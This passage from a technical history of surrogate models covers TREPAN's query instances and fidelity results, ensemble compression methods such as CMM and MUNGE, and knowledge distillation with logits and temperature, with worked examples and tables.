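The voting results are harder to explain. Each run had only about 390 training examples, yet removing the query instances made little difference. Uniform sampling did not hurt much either, although it would have produced voting records with a third of the votes missed. Perhaps the networks relied on so few votes that almost any sample was enough to copy them.

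Craven measured fidelity only on real test cases, so his comparison shows which queries produce the tree that best copies the network on real data. The results favor realistic queries for that purpose, but they cover only one algorithm and six tasks, and Craven reports no significance tests. A tree that did badly in his comparison could still have been the better description of how the network treats unusual inputs.

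### The telephone result

The strangest result came from the telephone data, which contained 2,686 examples of faults in local lines. Each had 10 discrete and 13 continuous features and belonged to one of three classes. The targets were the ensembles of twenty networks described earlier.

TREPAN's trees agreed with the ensembles on 89.3% of test cases when it used its usual query instances. Craven reports that this agreement, or fidelity, rose to over 95% without them. At those rates, disagreements across the whole data set would fall from about 287 to fewer than 135.

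TREPAN's fidelity improved even though it had much less data. Its first sample shrank by about three quarters, and samples lower in the tree, where fewer real examples remained, shrank by a larger share. The artificial instances must have reduced fidelity more than their extra labels improved it. Uniform sampling, which ignores even the frequencies of single values, produced still lower fidelity. On this task, fidelity was higher the more closely the sample resembled real data.

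Craven's explanation is that the telephone data had many known dependencies between features. The instance model ignored most of them, so the query instances misrepresented the cases the ensembles would face.

This is plausible, but Craven did not test it directly, for example by counting how many query instances broke a known dependency. The local instance models capture some dependencies but did not improve fidelity here, which seems to count against the idea. However, the standard telephone trees had fewer than ten internal nodes on average, so a typical path tested only some of the features and left many dependencies out of the model.

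The telephone result also helps answer the question Craven left open about local models. A more realistic sample did help, at least on this task, so the local models must have failed to provide one.

Outsiders could not easily check these results, because the telephone data were proprietary and Craven's appendix prints a sample tree for every problem except this one. The best-known accounts of TREPAN explain how it made its artificial instances, but they leave out that it once did much better without them. The 1995 paper by Craven and Shavlik covers neither the telephone task nor the comparison of query sources. Their 1997 article gives the accuracy and size of the telephone trees but not their fidelity, and refers readers to the thesis for details.

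### A Bayesian network as the instance model

As a remedy, Craven proposed building knowledge of the problem into the instance model, for example by using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows between features that depend on one another. Each feature has a table of probabilities, which depend on the values of the features whose arrows point to it. The Bayesian network is separate from the neural network that TREPAN is used to explain.

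For the smoking example, one arrow from "smokes now" to "has never smoked" is enough. The model first makes 40% of patients current smokers. It then sets "has never smoked" to true with probability 0 for the smokers and 2/3 for everyone else. This gives 40% current smokers, 40% who have never smoked and 20% former smokers, as in the real data.

Sampling becomes harder inside the tree. Suppose the path to a node requires that the patient has never smoked. If TREPAN still made 40% of patients current smokers, those patients could not meet the requirement. It has to infer from the requirement that no patient at this node currently smokes. Craven therefore notes that TREPAN would need to be combined with an inference algorithm for Bayesian networks.

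He left this for future work, so the thesis does not show how much of the lost fidelity a Bayesian network would recover. The telephone problem was a good candidate because people already knew many of the dependencies. For other problems, a program would have to learn them from the training data. When TREPAN most needs artificial instances, there may be too little data to do that.

### Later uses of TREPAN's queries

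According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), Dancey and colleagues kept TREPAN's method of sampling instances but used the sample to grow another kind of decision tree, while Faifer and colleagues built on TREPAN by adding other heuristics for generating artificial examples.

The name "TREPAN" sometimes refers to a version without artificial examples. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for turning neural networks into lists of rules, compares it with a simple TREPAN that learns only from the network's training data. This baseline is essentially Craven's variant without query instances. His results on six tasks suggest that it could be clearly weaker or clearly stronger than the full algorithm, depending on the data.

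Researchers are still studying the effect of artificial inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a paper on local surrogates, distinguishes the distribution used to fit a surrogate from the one used to evaluate it, and tests whether artificial inputs preserve the relationships between features.

Choosing queries is especially difficult for someone who has a network but not its training data. For example, in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) used random queries to a network that predicts whether credit card customers will default, and trained a decision tree on the network's outputs. The tree predicted "no default" for anyone whose payment in the previous month exceeded 373,000, whatever their payment history, and it had low fidelity on the network's training data.

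Like Craven, Marton and colleagues argue that a surrogate should match its target mainly where real cases are common. They avoid queries by training a second neural network to translate the first one's weights into a tree. They also warn that, without the real data, someone using random queries cannot calculate the tree's fidelity on real customers and may never notice that the explanation is wrong.

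## Compressing an ensemble into one model, 1996 to 2006

TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, so Craven could apply it unchanged to an ensemble of twenty networks. Other researchers soon used the same procedure to replace ensembles with single models that were easier to read or run. Ensembles had become a popular way to raise accuracy, but nobody could read one as a whole, even when each member was a small decision tree. Their memory use and running time also grew in proportion to the number of members.

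Most of these ensembles came from bagging, which Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced in 1996. A program builds a new training set by drawing examples at random from the original set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. The new set contains 63% of the original examples on average, some more than once. The program trains a model on this set, repeats the process perhaps 25 times, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Bagging helps with learning algorithms whose output changes a lot when the training data change a little, such as those that train decision trees and neural networks.

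### Born again trees and combined multiple models

In a 1996 technical report, Breiman and Nong Shang proposed "born again trees". They used an ensemble to label artificial examples and trained a single tree on those labels, hoping to keep some of the ensemble's accuracy in a form that people could read. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) reused the name for the stricter task of finding the smallest single tree that exactly reproduces an ensemble's predictions.

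Pedro Domingos, then at the University of California, Irvine, came to a similar procedure while asking why bagging works. One possible explanation was that the vote approximates Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability given the data. In *Why Does Bagging Work?* (1997), he tested this on 26 data sets and found that such weights usually made the ensemble less accurate than equal votes did. He favored another explanation, that ordinary learning algorithms prefer simple models too strongly and bagging corrects for this. To test it, he needed a way to compare the complexity of an ensemble with that of a single model.

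A single tree can reproduce the vote of an ensemble of trees exactly. It has a copy of the second tree at every leaf of the first, a copy of the third at every leaf of those copies, and so on, with each final leaf labeled with the result of the vote. But combining 25 trees with ten leaves each would give 10²⁵ leaves, far more than the ensemble's decisions are likely to need. Domingos therefore generated a large number of random examples, had the ensemble classify them, and ran the original learning algorithm, C4.5 with an extension that turns its trees into rules, on the labeled examples.

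Bagging reduced the error on 22 of the 26 data sets. On 18 of those 22, the relearned rules also had a lower error than rules learned directly from the data, and on average they achieved 60% of bagging's reduction. The relearned rules were more complex than the direct rules in every case, typically with two to six times as many conditions and conclusions in total.

Domingos took the added complexity as support for the second explanation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the relearned rules came from a much larger training set, and algorithms like C4.5 often produce larger models from more examples. Domingos also varied the amount of pruning and the number of artificial examples, and found that error tended to fall as complexity rose. This result fits the explanation but does not separate the two causes.

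Domingos also turned the procedure into a practical method called CMM (combined multiple models), presented at a machine-learning conference in 1997. A journal article, Domingos (1998), argues that a learner's output must be accurate, stable and comprehensible to qualify as knowledge. Ensembles lack only comprehensibility. CMM adds the original training examples to the artificial ones before relearning, and the user can trade the new model's accuracy against its size by changing the number of artificial examples.

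Domingos's *Why Does Bagging Work?* cites no research on rule extraction, although its main step is pedagogical extraction with an ensemble as the oracle. By 1999 he was citing both Craven's thesis and Breiman and Shang's report.

### Choosing one tree from the ensemble

In 2002, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana used an ensemble as an oracle to select one of its own trees, instead of training a new model on its answers (*From Ensemble Methods To Comprehensible Models*). The ensemble contained a very large number of trees that shared branches, and the selected tree was the one that agreed best with the combined prediction. The training data were of little use for this comparison, because unpruned trees may classify every training example correctly and so agree on all of them. Ferri and colleagues therefore made artificial examples, copying the value of each feature from a separately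 chosen training example. This treats the features as independent, as TREPAN's instance model does at the top of a tree.

They compared several measures of agreement. One was the kappa statistic, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (θ − θ₂)/(1 − θ₂)

Here θ is the fidelity, and θ₂ is the agreement expected if both models gave each class as often as they do now, but independently of each other. In the earlier example, the program always returns "healthy" and the network does so for 95 of every 100 patients, so θ is 0.95. The agreement expected by chance, θ₂, is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, which is also 0.95, so κ is 0 despite the high fidelity.

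On 13 data sets, the geometric mean accuracy was 82.4% for the first tree grown, 85.5% for the ensemble, 83.8% for the tree chosen by kappa, and 83.5% for the tree chosen by plain agreement. Kappa's small lead over plain agreement disappears without the smallest data set, which has 35 examples. The experiment tested only whether kappa picks more accurate trees, so this result doesn't count against kappa as a measure of fidelity.

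### Ten networks replaced by one

In 2000, Zeng and Martinez at Brigham Young University used the procedure for a different purpose, which was to save storage and computation. In *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*, they trained a single neural network to imitate an ensemble of ten classifiers. The surrogate did not need to be readable for this purpose.

1. Draw an artificial example one feature at a time, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. For a continuous feature, divide the range into ten equal intervals, choose one according to its share of the training examples, and take a value inside it.
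2. Run the example through the ensemble and record the share of votes for each class.
3. Keep the example only if its winning class has not filled its quota. The quotas match the proportions of the classes that the ensemble assigns to the original training examples.
4. When all the quotas are full, train the new network to output the vote shares.

The quotas keep any class from being too common, but they don't prevent impossible combinations of features, such as a patient who both smokes and has never smoked.

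Step 4 was the main innovation. If seven networks vote "disease" for a patient and three vote "okay", the training target is (0.7, 0.3). Craven and Shavlik, like Domingos, recorded only the winning class, so this patient would have looked the same as one for whom all ten networks voted "disease". In knowledge distillation, targets like Zeng and Martinez's are called soft targets.

They tested the method on 16 small and medium-sized data sets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, using only 500 artificial examples for each new network. For comparison, they trained other networks on only the winning class. The table gives averages over all 16 data sets.

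| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with the ensemble | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on the true classes | 77.1% | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| One network trained on the winning class | 78.1% | 91.6% | Not reported |
| One network trained on vote shares | 78.8% | 93.7% | 14.6 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 78.9% | 100% | 79 |

On 14 of the 16 data sets, training on vote shares gave higher agreement than training on the winning class. The new network had about twice as many hidden units as an ordinary one but needed only 19% of the ensemble's storage on average. Zeng and Martinez reason that computation falls in proportion to storage, though they report no running times.

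Their headline measure was the share of the ensemble's gain in accuracy that the surrogate retained:

(78.8 − 77.1)/(78.9 − 77.1) = 94%

Domingos's 60% is the same kind of figure. Dragos Margineantu and Thomas Dietterich had retained about 80% by discarding most of the trees in an ensemble, but their method still required storing several trees.

The new network recovered almost all of the gain in accuracy but removed less than half of the disagreement with the ensemble. A network trained on the true classes disagreed with the ensemble on 11.5% of test cases, while the new network disagreed on 6.3%.

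The German credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks, show how this can happen. The ensemble was right on 75.3% of them and the new network on 75.0%, but they agreed on only 88.9%. By the same calculation as for TREPAN's trees, only the new network was right on 5.4% of applicants, and only the ensemble on 5.7%. Replacing the ensemble with the network would leave a bank's error rate almost unchanged but give about 111 applicants a different answer.

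Zeng and Martinez cite Craven and Shavlik's papers on extracting rules and trees, and Domingos's 1997 conference paper, as earlier examples of converting one kind of model into another. They also cite Breiman's paper on bagging, but not the work on born again trees.

### *Model Compression* and MUNGE

Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil, of Cornell University, published *Model Compression* in 2006. In a talk with the same title, Caruana (2007) compares ten learning methods on nine measures of performance, then explains the problem behind this work. Ensembles that combined selected models from all ten methods performed extremely well but were too complex for many applications. They could mix trees, neural networks and other kinds of model, so there was no simple way to merge their parts into one model. A method that used only the ensemble's outputs avoided this difficulty.

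According to Bodensteiner's master's thesis *Knowledge distillation* (University of Munich, 2020), the 2006 paper aimed to compress large ensembles into small, fast neural networks with negligible loss in predictive performance. It tested networks with 4 to 256 hidden units on eight two-class tasks. The saving can be large because the network's size does not depend on the number of models in the ensemble. *Robust Model Compression Using Deep Hypotheses* (Armstrong and Gilad-Bachrach, 2021) cites the 2006 paper for the finding that small models made by compression often outperform models trained small from the start.

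The paper's best-known contribution is MUNGE, a procedure for making artificial data. It has three settings: the number of passes through the data, a swap probability p and a variance parameter s. Bodensteiner sets it out in these steps:

1. Find each training example's nearest neighbour, after scaling the numerical features so that they are comparable.
2. Copy the training data without their classes.
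3. Visit each example in the copy and consider its features one at a time. With probability p, exchange the feature's value with the neighbour's.
4. If the feature is numerical, make the exchange approximate. Draw each new value from a normal distribution centred on the other example's value, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two values divided by s.
5. Save the altered copy and start again from the original data, until the required number of passes is complete.

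The ensemble then labels all the saved examples, and the small network learns from them. Each pass starts from the original data, so repeated swaps don't move the examples steadily further from it.

### Two patients in MUNGE

In an invented example with p = 0.2 and s = 2, two patients are each other's nearest neighbour. Their ages differ by ten years, so the standard deviation for age is 10/2 = 5. When the program visits patient A, it happens to select "smokes now" and age but not "has never smoked".

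| Patient | Smokes now | Has never smoked | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | yes | no | 50 |
| B before | no | yes | 60 |
| A after | no | no | 58 |
| B after | yes | yes | 47 |

The new A is a former smoker aged 58, which is possible, but the new B both smokes and has never smoked. MUNGE swaps each feature independently, so it can swap one smoking feature without the other. On a first visit to this pair, the chance that it swaps exactly one of them and creates an impossible patient is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

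Because MUNGE uses nearest neighbours, such accidents become rarer as the data set grows. If the data also include patient C, who smokes and is 52, C becomes A's nearest neighbour. Both give the same answers about smoking, so swapping those answers changes nothing. If the program selects age, it draws A's new age from a distribution centred on 52 with a standard deviation of 1. When most patients have a neighbour like this, MUNGE largely preserves the dependency between the two smoking features without estimating it. By contrast, drawing each feature separately made 16% of the patients impossible in the earlier example of 100 patients.

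Unusual examples get less protection from impossible combinations. B is the only person in the data who has never smoked, so B's nearest neighbour is still a smoker. The same problem can arise when there are many features and few examples. In Craven's 468 DNA sequences, for instance, even the nearest neighbour may differ at many of the 57 positions. Lowering the swap probability produces fewer impossible combinations but leaves more of the artificial examples nearly identical to real ones.

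Bodensteiner reports that in the 2006 tests, networks trained on MUNGE's examples outperformed those trained on points drawn at random from the whole range of the data, many of them completely unrealistic. This agrees with Craven's finding that realistic queries usually gave more faithful trees, though the 2006 tests measured the networks' performance rather than their fidelity.

Bodensteiner also tested a modified MUNGE on 19 two-class data sets. The targets were two types of tree ensemble, random forests and boosted trees, as well as support vector machines. On every data set, a network trained on the target's answers was more accurate than one trained directly on the data. Its error rate was within about one percentage point of the target's on 18 of the data sets. On the other, which was the largest with 45,312 examples, the gap was almost ten points.

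These results are stronger evidence for training on a target model's predictions than for MUNGE itself. Bodensteiner mixed real examples with the artificial ones, trained on class probabilities, and chose tasks on which the targets were among the best models known. The real examples were a precaution against settings that produce very unrealistic data. A target may make strange predictions on such data, and a network trained to copy them can perform worse on realistic cases.

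Zeng and Martinez used this kind of compression in 2000 on 16 data sets, some with two classes and several with more, such as one on three species of iris. They used vote shares as class probabilities. Bodensteiner, however, credits the 2006 paper with introducing the method for two-class problems, and dates its extension to more classes and to class probabilities to 2015.

### Different measures for different goals

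In 2003, Zhou and two colleagues published an algorithm for extracting rules from an ensemble of networks. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another gave moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The question of which to prefer led Zhou to argue in 2004 that people should judge a surrogate according to its purpose.

The standard framework, from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, did not help because it required both fidelity and accuracy, along with consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify test cases the same way. Zhou dropped fidelity when the aim was a readable system (rule extraction "using" neural networks) and accuracy when the aim was to explain the network (rule extraction "for" neural networks), keeping the other three criteria in each case.

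The criteria for the "using" case are almost the same as those Domingos set in 1998, when he called for output that is accurate, stable and comprehensible. Zhou cites the TREPAN paper but not Domingos, Breiman and Shang, or Zeng and Martinez.

Compression fits neither half of the framework, because a compressed model does not have to be readable. Its users care about accuracy, storage and speed, and sometimes about fidelity. Zeng and Martinez define their task as giving the same answers as the ensemble with high probability, which is fidelity, but they summarise their success by how much of the gain in accuracy the compressed model retains. The two measures differ widely on the German credit data.

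Fidelity also counts all disagreements equally, although a surrogate copies the ensemble worse when it goes against a 10–0 vote than a 6–4 vote. Armstrong and Gilad-Bachrach account for this with a measure called depth. On a single input, depth is the share of the ensemble's members that give the same class as the surrogate. The surrogate's overall depth is the lowest such share on any input in the sample. If the ensemble has ten networks, a surrogate that goes against the majority only when the vote is 6–4 has a depth of 0.4, while one that goes against a unanimous vote even once has a depth of 0. Because a few odd inputs can greatly lower this score, their compression algorithm allows the surrogate to have a lower depth on a small fraction of the sample.

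## Knowledge distillation in 2014 and 2015

By the early 2010s, the most accurate networks for speech and images had several hidden layers, but it was unclear why the extra layers helped. Ba and Caruana (2014) investigated this in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* using compression, which Caruana and his co-authors had used in 2006 to reduce the computation needed to run ensembles. If a shallow network, with a single hidden layer, could learn to reproduce a deep one, then the function that the deep network had learned did not require depth.

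Researchers in this field call the target model the teacher and the surrogate the student. The student learns to match the teacher on a set of inputs known as the transfer set.

### Training on logits

The output layer of a network first computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_N of N classes into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

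Ba and Caruana trained the student on the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities. If the transfer set has M examples, and the student's logits are zᵢ and the teacher's vᵢ, training minimises the squared error

L = (1/2M) Σ Σᵢ (zᵢ − vᵢ)²

where the outer sum runs over the examples.

They explain this choice with the example of a teacher whose logits for three classes are 10, 20 and 30. The corresponding probabilities are about 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.9999. These probabilities show that the second class is about 20,000 times as likely as the first, which a label naming only the third class would not. But a student trained on them in the usual way learns almost nothing from the first two, because they are so close to zero. Training with squared error on the logits instead gives all three classes equal weight.

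Their other argument is that the softmax hides the difference between logits of −10, 0 and 10 and logits of 10, 20 and 30, which give exactly the same probabilities. This is less convincing, because that difference may mean nothing. Adding the same number to every logit never changes a prediction or the usual training loss.

### Shallow students on speech and images

The main test used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. The networks assigned each short stretch of sound to one of 183 classes, three for each of 61 speech sounds, or phones. The phone error rate is the number of mistakes in the recognised sequence divided by the number of phones spoken. The teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks, a type of network that applies the same small set of weights at many positions in the input.

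| Model | Trained on | Parameters | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | Teacher's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Deep, three hidden layers | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | Teacher's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |
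| Single convolutional network | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine (the teacher) | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

The small, shallow student did slightly better than a deep network with the same number of parameters. A shallow network of that size can therefore represent a function at least as good as the one the deep network learned, even though training on the labels did not find it. The comparison does not show that depth is useless, because the student learned from a much better teacher, an ensemble, and a deep student of the same ensemble might have done better still.

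The small student also recovered only 33% of the gap between the ensemble and a shallow network trained on labels (1.5 of 4.6 percentage points), while the large one recovered 71%. Ba and Caruana blame the remaining gap on a lack of unlabeled data. They had no further recordings of the same kind, so they reused the 1.1 million training examples without their labels. They say compression works best with a very large unlabeled set that excludes the training examples, because the teacher may have overfitted those examples and its outputs on them may add little information beyond the labels.

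For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, Ba and Caruana added a million unlabeled images from a similar source to the 50,000 training images. The student's error rate was 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for the same network trained on labels and 11.0% for the teacher, an ensemble of four networks. But this student had a convolutional layer as well as an ordinary hidden layer, and it had 70 million parameters, over 30 times as many as one of the teacher's networks.

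Two years later, Caruana and a larger group reached a different answer in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras et al., 2016), whose abstract begins with "Yes, they do." They returned to CIFAR-10 with a stronger teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks with 93.8% accuracy, and limited the students to 31.6 million parameters. They searched systematically for the best settings for each type of student, so that a failure would not simply reflect poor training. The best student with one hidden layer and no convolution reached 70.2% accuracy. One convolutional layer raised this to 87.7%, and four raised it to 92.6%.

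Training on the teacher's outputs still helped every convolutional student. Among networks with 10 million parameters, it raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.3% for those with one convolutional layer and from about 91.8% to 92.6% for those with four. The 2014 result on speech remains valid, but it does not extend to a task where the network's structure matters more.

### Why a teacher's outputs can be better than the truth

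Ba and Caruana suggest several reasons why a student can learn more from a teacher than from the true labels. The teacher may correct some mislabeled examples. Its outputs may be easier to learn than the labels, which can depend on information missing from the inputs. The outputs also show which examples are difficult and which classes are similar.

One of the five anonymous NIPS reviewers of *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* objected that the paper could easily have tested some of these explanations but had not. Another asked whether evenly softened labels would work as well as the teacher's outputs, for instance with 0.95 for the true class and the remaining 0.05 divided equally among the other 182 classes. Ba and Caruana replied that they had tried softened labels and got much worse results than with the teacher's outputs. This suggests that students benefit from the particular values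 a teacher gives to the wrong classes, and not just from less extreme targets.

### Distillation and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its usual name, distillation, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought the method had been neglected because people equated a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to imagine moving that knowledge to a different network. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical rule extraction methods had also treated networks as such mappings two decades earlier.

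Hinton, Vinyals and Dean were interested in the probabilities that a network gives to the wrong classes. A good network might give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. They called this hidden information "dark knowledge" in the slides of a talk on the same work, also titled *Dark knowledge*. The vote shares that Zeng and Martinez used as soft targets in 2000 could not represent such small probabilities, because with ten networks the smallest share above zero is 10%.

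To make the small probabilities count, Hinton and colleagues divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Ordinary networks use T = 1. Suppose that the BMW picture has the logits from Ba and Caruana's example.

| Class | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.016 |
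| Garbage truck | 20 | 0.000045 | 0.117 |
| BMW | 30 | 0.99995 | 0.867 |

At T = 5, the exponentials are e², e⁴ and e⁶, or about 7.4, 54.6 and 403.4. Dividing each by their sum gives the last column. The order of the classes is the same, but the garbage truck's probability is now large enough to affect training. The student trains at the same temperature, then uses T = 1 afterwards.

When the true labels are available, training combines two losses. Both use the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the target probabilities p. If y is the true label and w its weight, the combined loss is

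(1 − w) T² H(p at T, q at T) + w H(y, q at T = 1)

Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when they gave the label loss a much lower weight than the loss for matching the teacher. A small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and they found that it helped if the student erred towards the right answer. In Zhou's terms, the label loss favors accuracy over fidelity.

### From soft targets back to logits

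The factor T² and the link to Ba and Caruana's method both come from the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that training makes to each logit. For the soft targets alone, without the factor T², the gradient of the loss C for the student's logit zᵢ is

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

When T is much larger than the logits, exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T, so

qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

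and the same holds for pᵢ with the teacher's logits vᵢ. If each model's logits average zero on every example, both denominators equal N, which leaves

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²)

Apart from the constant 1/(NT²), this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², so distillation at high temperatures amounts to matching logits by squared error. The gradient also shrinks in proportion to 1/T². Multiplying the soft-target loss by T² compensates, so that changing the temperature does not also change the balance between soft targets and labels.

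The BMW example shows how far these approximations hold. Suppose a student has logits of 30 for BMW, 20 for carrot and 10 for garbage truck. It picks the right class but wrongly ranks carrot above garbage truck. Training on the true label barely corrects this, because the student already gives BMW a probability of 0.99995. The table gives the gradient for the carrot logit, multiplied by T².

| Temperature | Gradient × T² |
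|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000045 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 3.16 |
| High-temperature limit | 3.33 |

The soft targets barely correct the mistake at a temperature of T = 1, and their correction is about 11,000 times as strong at T = 5. The factor T² keeps the balance between soft and hard targets steady only at high temperatures.

Matching every logit is not always best. Ordinary training barely constrains very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, and distillation at lower temperatures gives them little weight. In tests on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better.

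In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) checked the assumption that logits average zero. They trained students on soft targets, without labels, using CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The teacher's logits did average almost zero, but the average of the student's logits moved further from zero as the temperature rose. Without the assumption, distillation in the high-temperature limit trains the student to match only the differences between the teacher's logits, while the squared error also trains it to match their average.

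Ba and Caruana's second argument describes the same difference, with the example that the logits 10, 20, 30 and −10, 0, 10 give the same probabilities. Across five student sizes, accuracy was 0.03 to 0.45 percentage points higher with the squared error than with the limit. The teacher's average logit stayed close to zero, so this small gain can't have come from information in the average.

Temperature made a larger difference. The smallest student reached 72.9% accuracy at T = 1, 74.9% at T = 5 and 75.2% at T = 20, compared with 72.7% for the same network trained on labels. At T = 1, three of the five students did worse than the same networks trained on labels. However, Kim and colleagues found that low temperatures worked better than matching logits when many training labels were wrong.

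### Digits missing from the transfer set

The best-known experiments in the 2015 paper use MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and 10,000 test images. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Hinton and colleagues trained it with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and shifted the images by up to two pixels. The teacher made 67 test errors. A network with two layers of 800 units, trained without dropout or shifted images, made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the teacher's soft targets at T = 20, it made 74.

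Distillation thus eliminated 72 of the 79 extra errors that the smaller network made relative to the larger one, although the transfer set contained no shifted images. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network trained without it had no protection against overfitting. A stricter test would have compared the student with a network of the same size trained with dropout and shifted images.

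Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student, unlike the teacher, never saw one in training. It still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly and made 206 errors on the full test set. Most of its errors on 3s came from a bias for that class that was much too low, as one would expect when 3 is never the right answer in training. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the errors on 3s from 133 to 14, so the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s. Errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95.

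The soft targets make this possible. One handwritten 2 may look a little like a 3, and another more like a 7. The teacher's probabilities reflect these resemblances, and the student learns from them which shapes count towards a 3. The 98.6% is slightly optimistic, however, because the experimenters used the test images to choose the size of the correction.

In a more extreme version, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student misclassified 47.3% of all test digits, and 13.2% after a similar correction to its biases for 7 and 8.

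Müller, Kornblith and Hinton obtained a related result in *Subclass Distillation* (2020). They trained a teacher to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and had it divide each group into five subclasses. They trained the student only on the relative probabilities of the subclasses within each group, without indicating which group was more likely. It still learned to tell the two groups apart, with an error rate of 2.06%.

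These results depend on having enough classes. According to Müller and colleagues, the information in a label grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, while the information in soft targets grows in proportion to the number of classes. With two classes, the teacher supplies only one number per example. When Müller and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, ordinary distillation raised a student's accuracy from 89.1% to 90.1%, and distillation with subclasses raised it to 91.4%. Craven and Shavlik's four tasks of 1995 all had two classes, so soft targets would have added only one number to each of TREPAN's queries.

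### A speech recogniser distilled from ten

The largest test of distillation in the 2015 paper used a slightly outdated version of the network behind voice search on Android phones. The network had 85 million parameters and assigned each short frame of sound to one of 14,000 classes. Hinton and colleagues trained ten such networks on about 2,000 hours of speech, starting each from different random weights, and distilled them into one network of the same size.

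| Model | Frames classified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network trained on labels | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept 1.9 points of the ensemble's 2.2-point gain in frame accuracy, or 86%. Domingos reported 60% and Zeng and Martinez reported 94%, both on far smaller problems.

In another experiment, a new network learned from just 3% of the speech data. With labels alone, it classified at most 44.5% of frames correctly, and then its accuracy fell. With soft targets from a network trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, less than two percentage points below that network. The soft targets carried over what that network had learned from the rest of the data, so the result does not show that 3% would have been enough on its own.

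### What the two papers measured

Ba and Caruana's argument depends on whether a shallow network can "learn to mimic a deep net with high fidelity". Hinton and colleagues describe training a small model to generalise in the same way as a large one. Both papers report error rates and accuracy, but neither reports how often a student and its teacher gave the same answer.

As with TREPAN's trees, the two models' accuracy figures give only upper and lower bounds on fidelity. Where fidelity falls between them depends on how often the models err on the same examples. With more than two classes, these shared errors count as agreement only if both models give the same wrong answer.

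| Student and teacher | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana | 85.8% | 89.0% | 74.8% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 without convolution, Urban and colleagues | 70.2% | 93.8% | 64.0% | 76.4% |
| MNIST, Hinton and colleagues | 99.26% | 99.33% | 98.59% | 99.93% |
| Speech frames, Hinton and colleagues | 60.8% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 99.7% |

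On MNIST, fidelity must have been high because both networks were nearly always right, but the student's 74 errors could include all 67 of the teacher's or none of them. The speech figures show only that fidelity was at least 21.9%, though it was surely far higher because the student trained on the ensemble's outputs. Accuracy alone shows that Urban and colleagues' student was a poor copy of its teacher.

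Ba and Caruana's argument concerns whether a shallow network can learn the same function as a deep one. Accuracy is a reasonable measure for a company that wants a faster speech recogniser, but it is less suited to this question. Their evidence shows that shallow networks can be about as accurate as some deep ones on speech, which is a weaker claim.

### No citations to rule extraction

Neither paper cites any work on rule extraction, and neither mentions Craven and Shavlik, Domingos, Breiman and Shang, or Zeng and Martinez. Both cite the 2006 work on compression as their starting point. Ba and Caruana list 21 references, two from 1989 and none from the 1990s. Hinton and colleagues list nine, and the only one from the 1990s is a 1991 paper on mixtures of experts, a way of dividing a task among several networks.

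None of the five NIPS reviewers mentioned rule extraction or TREPAN either, although Craven and Shavlik had presented TREPAN at the same conference in 1995. One reviewer did point out that similar methods already existed, and gave an example from speech recognition in which a simpler model learns from a network's class probabilities.

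## Whether a student network agrees with its teacher

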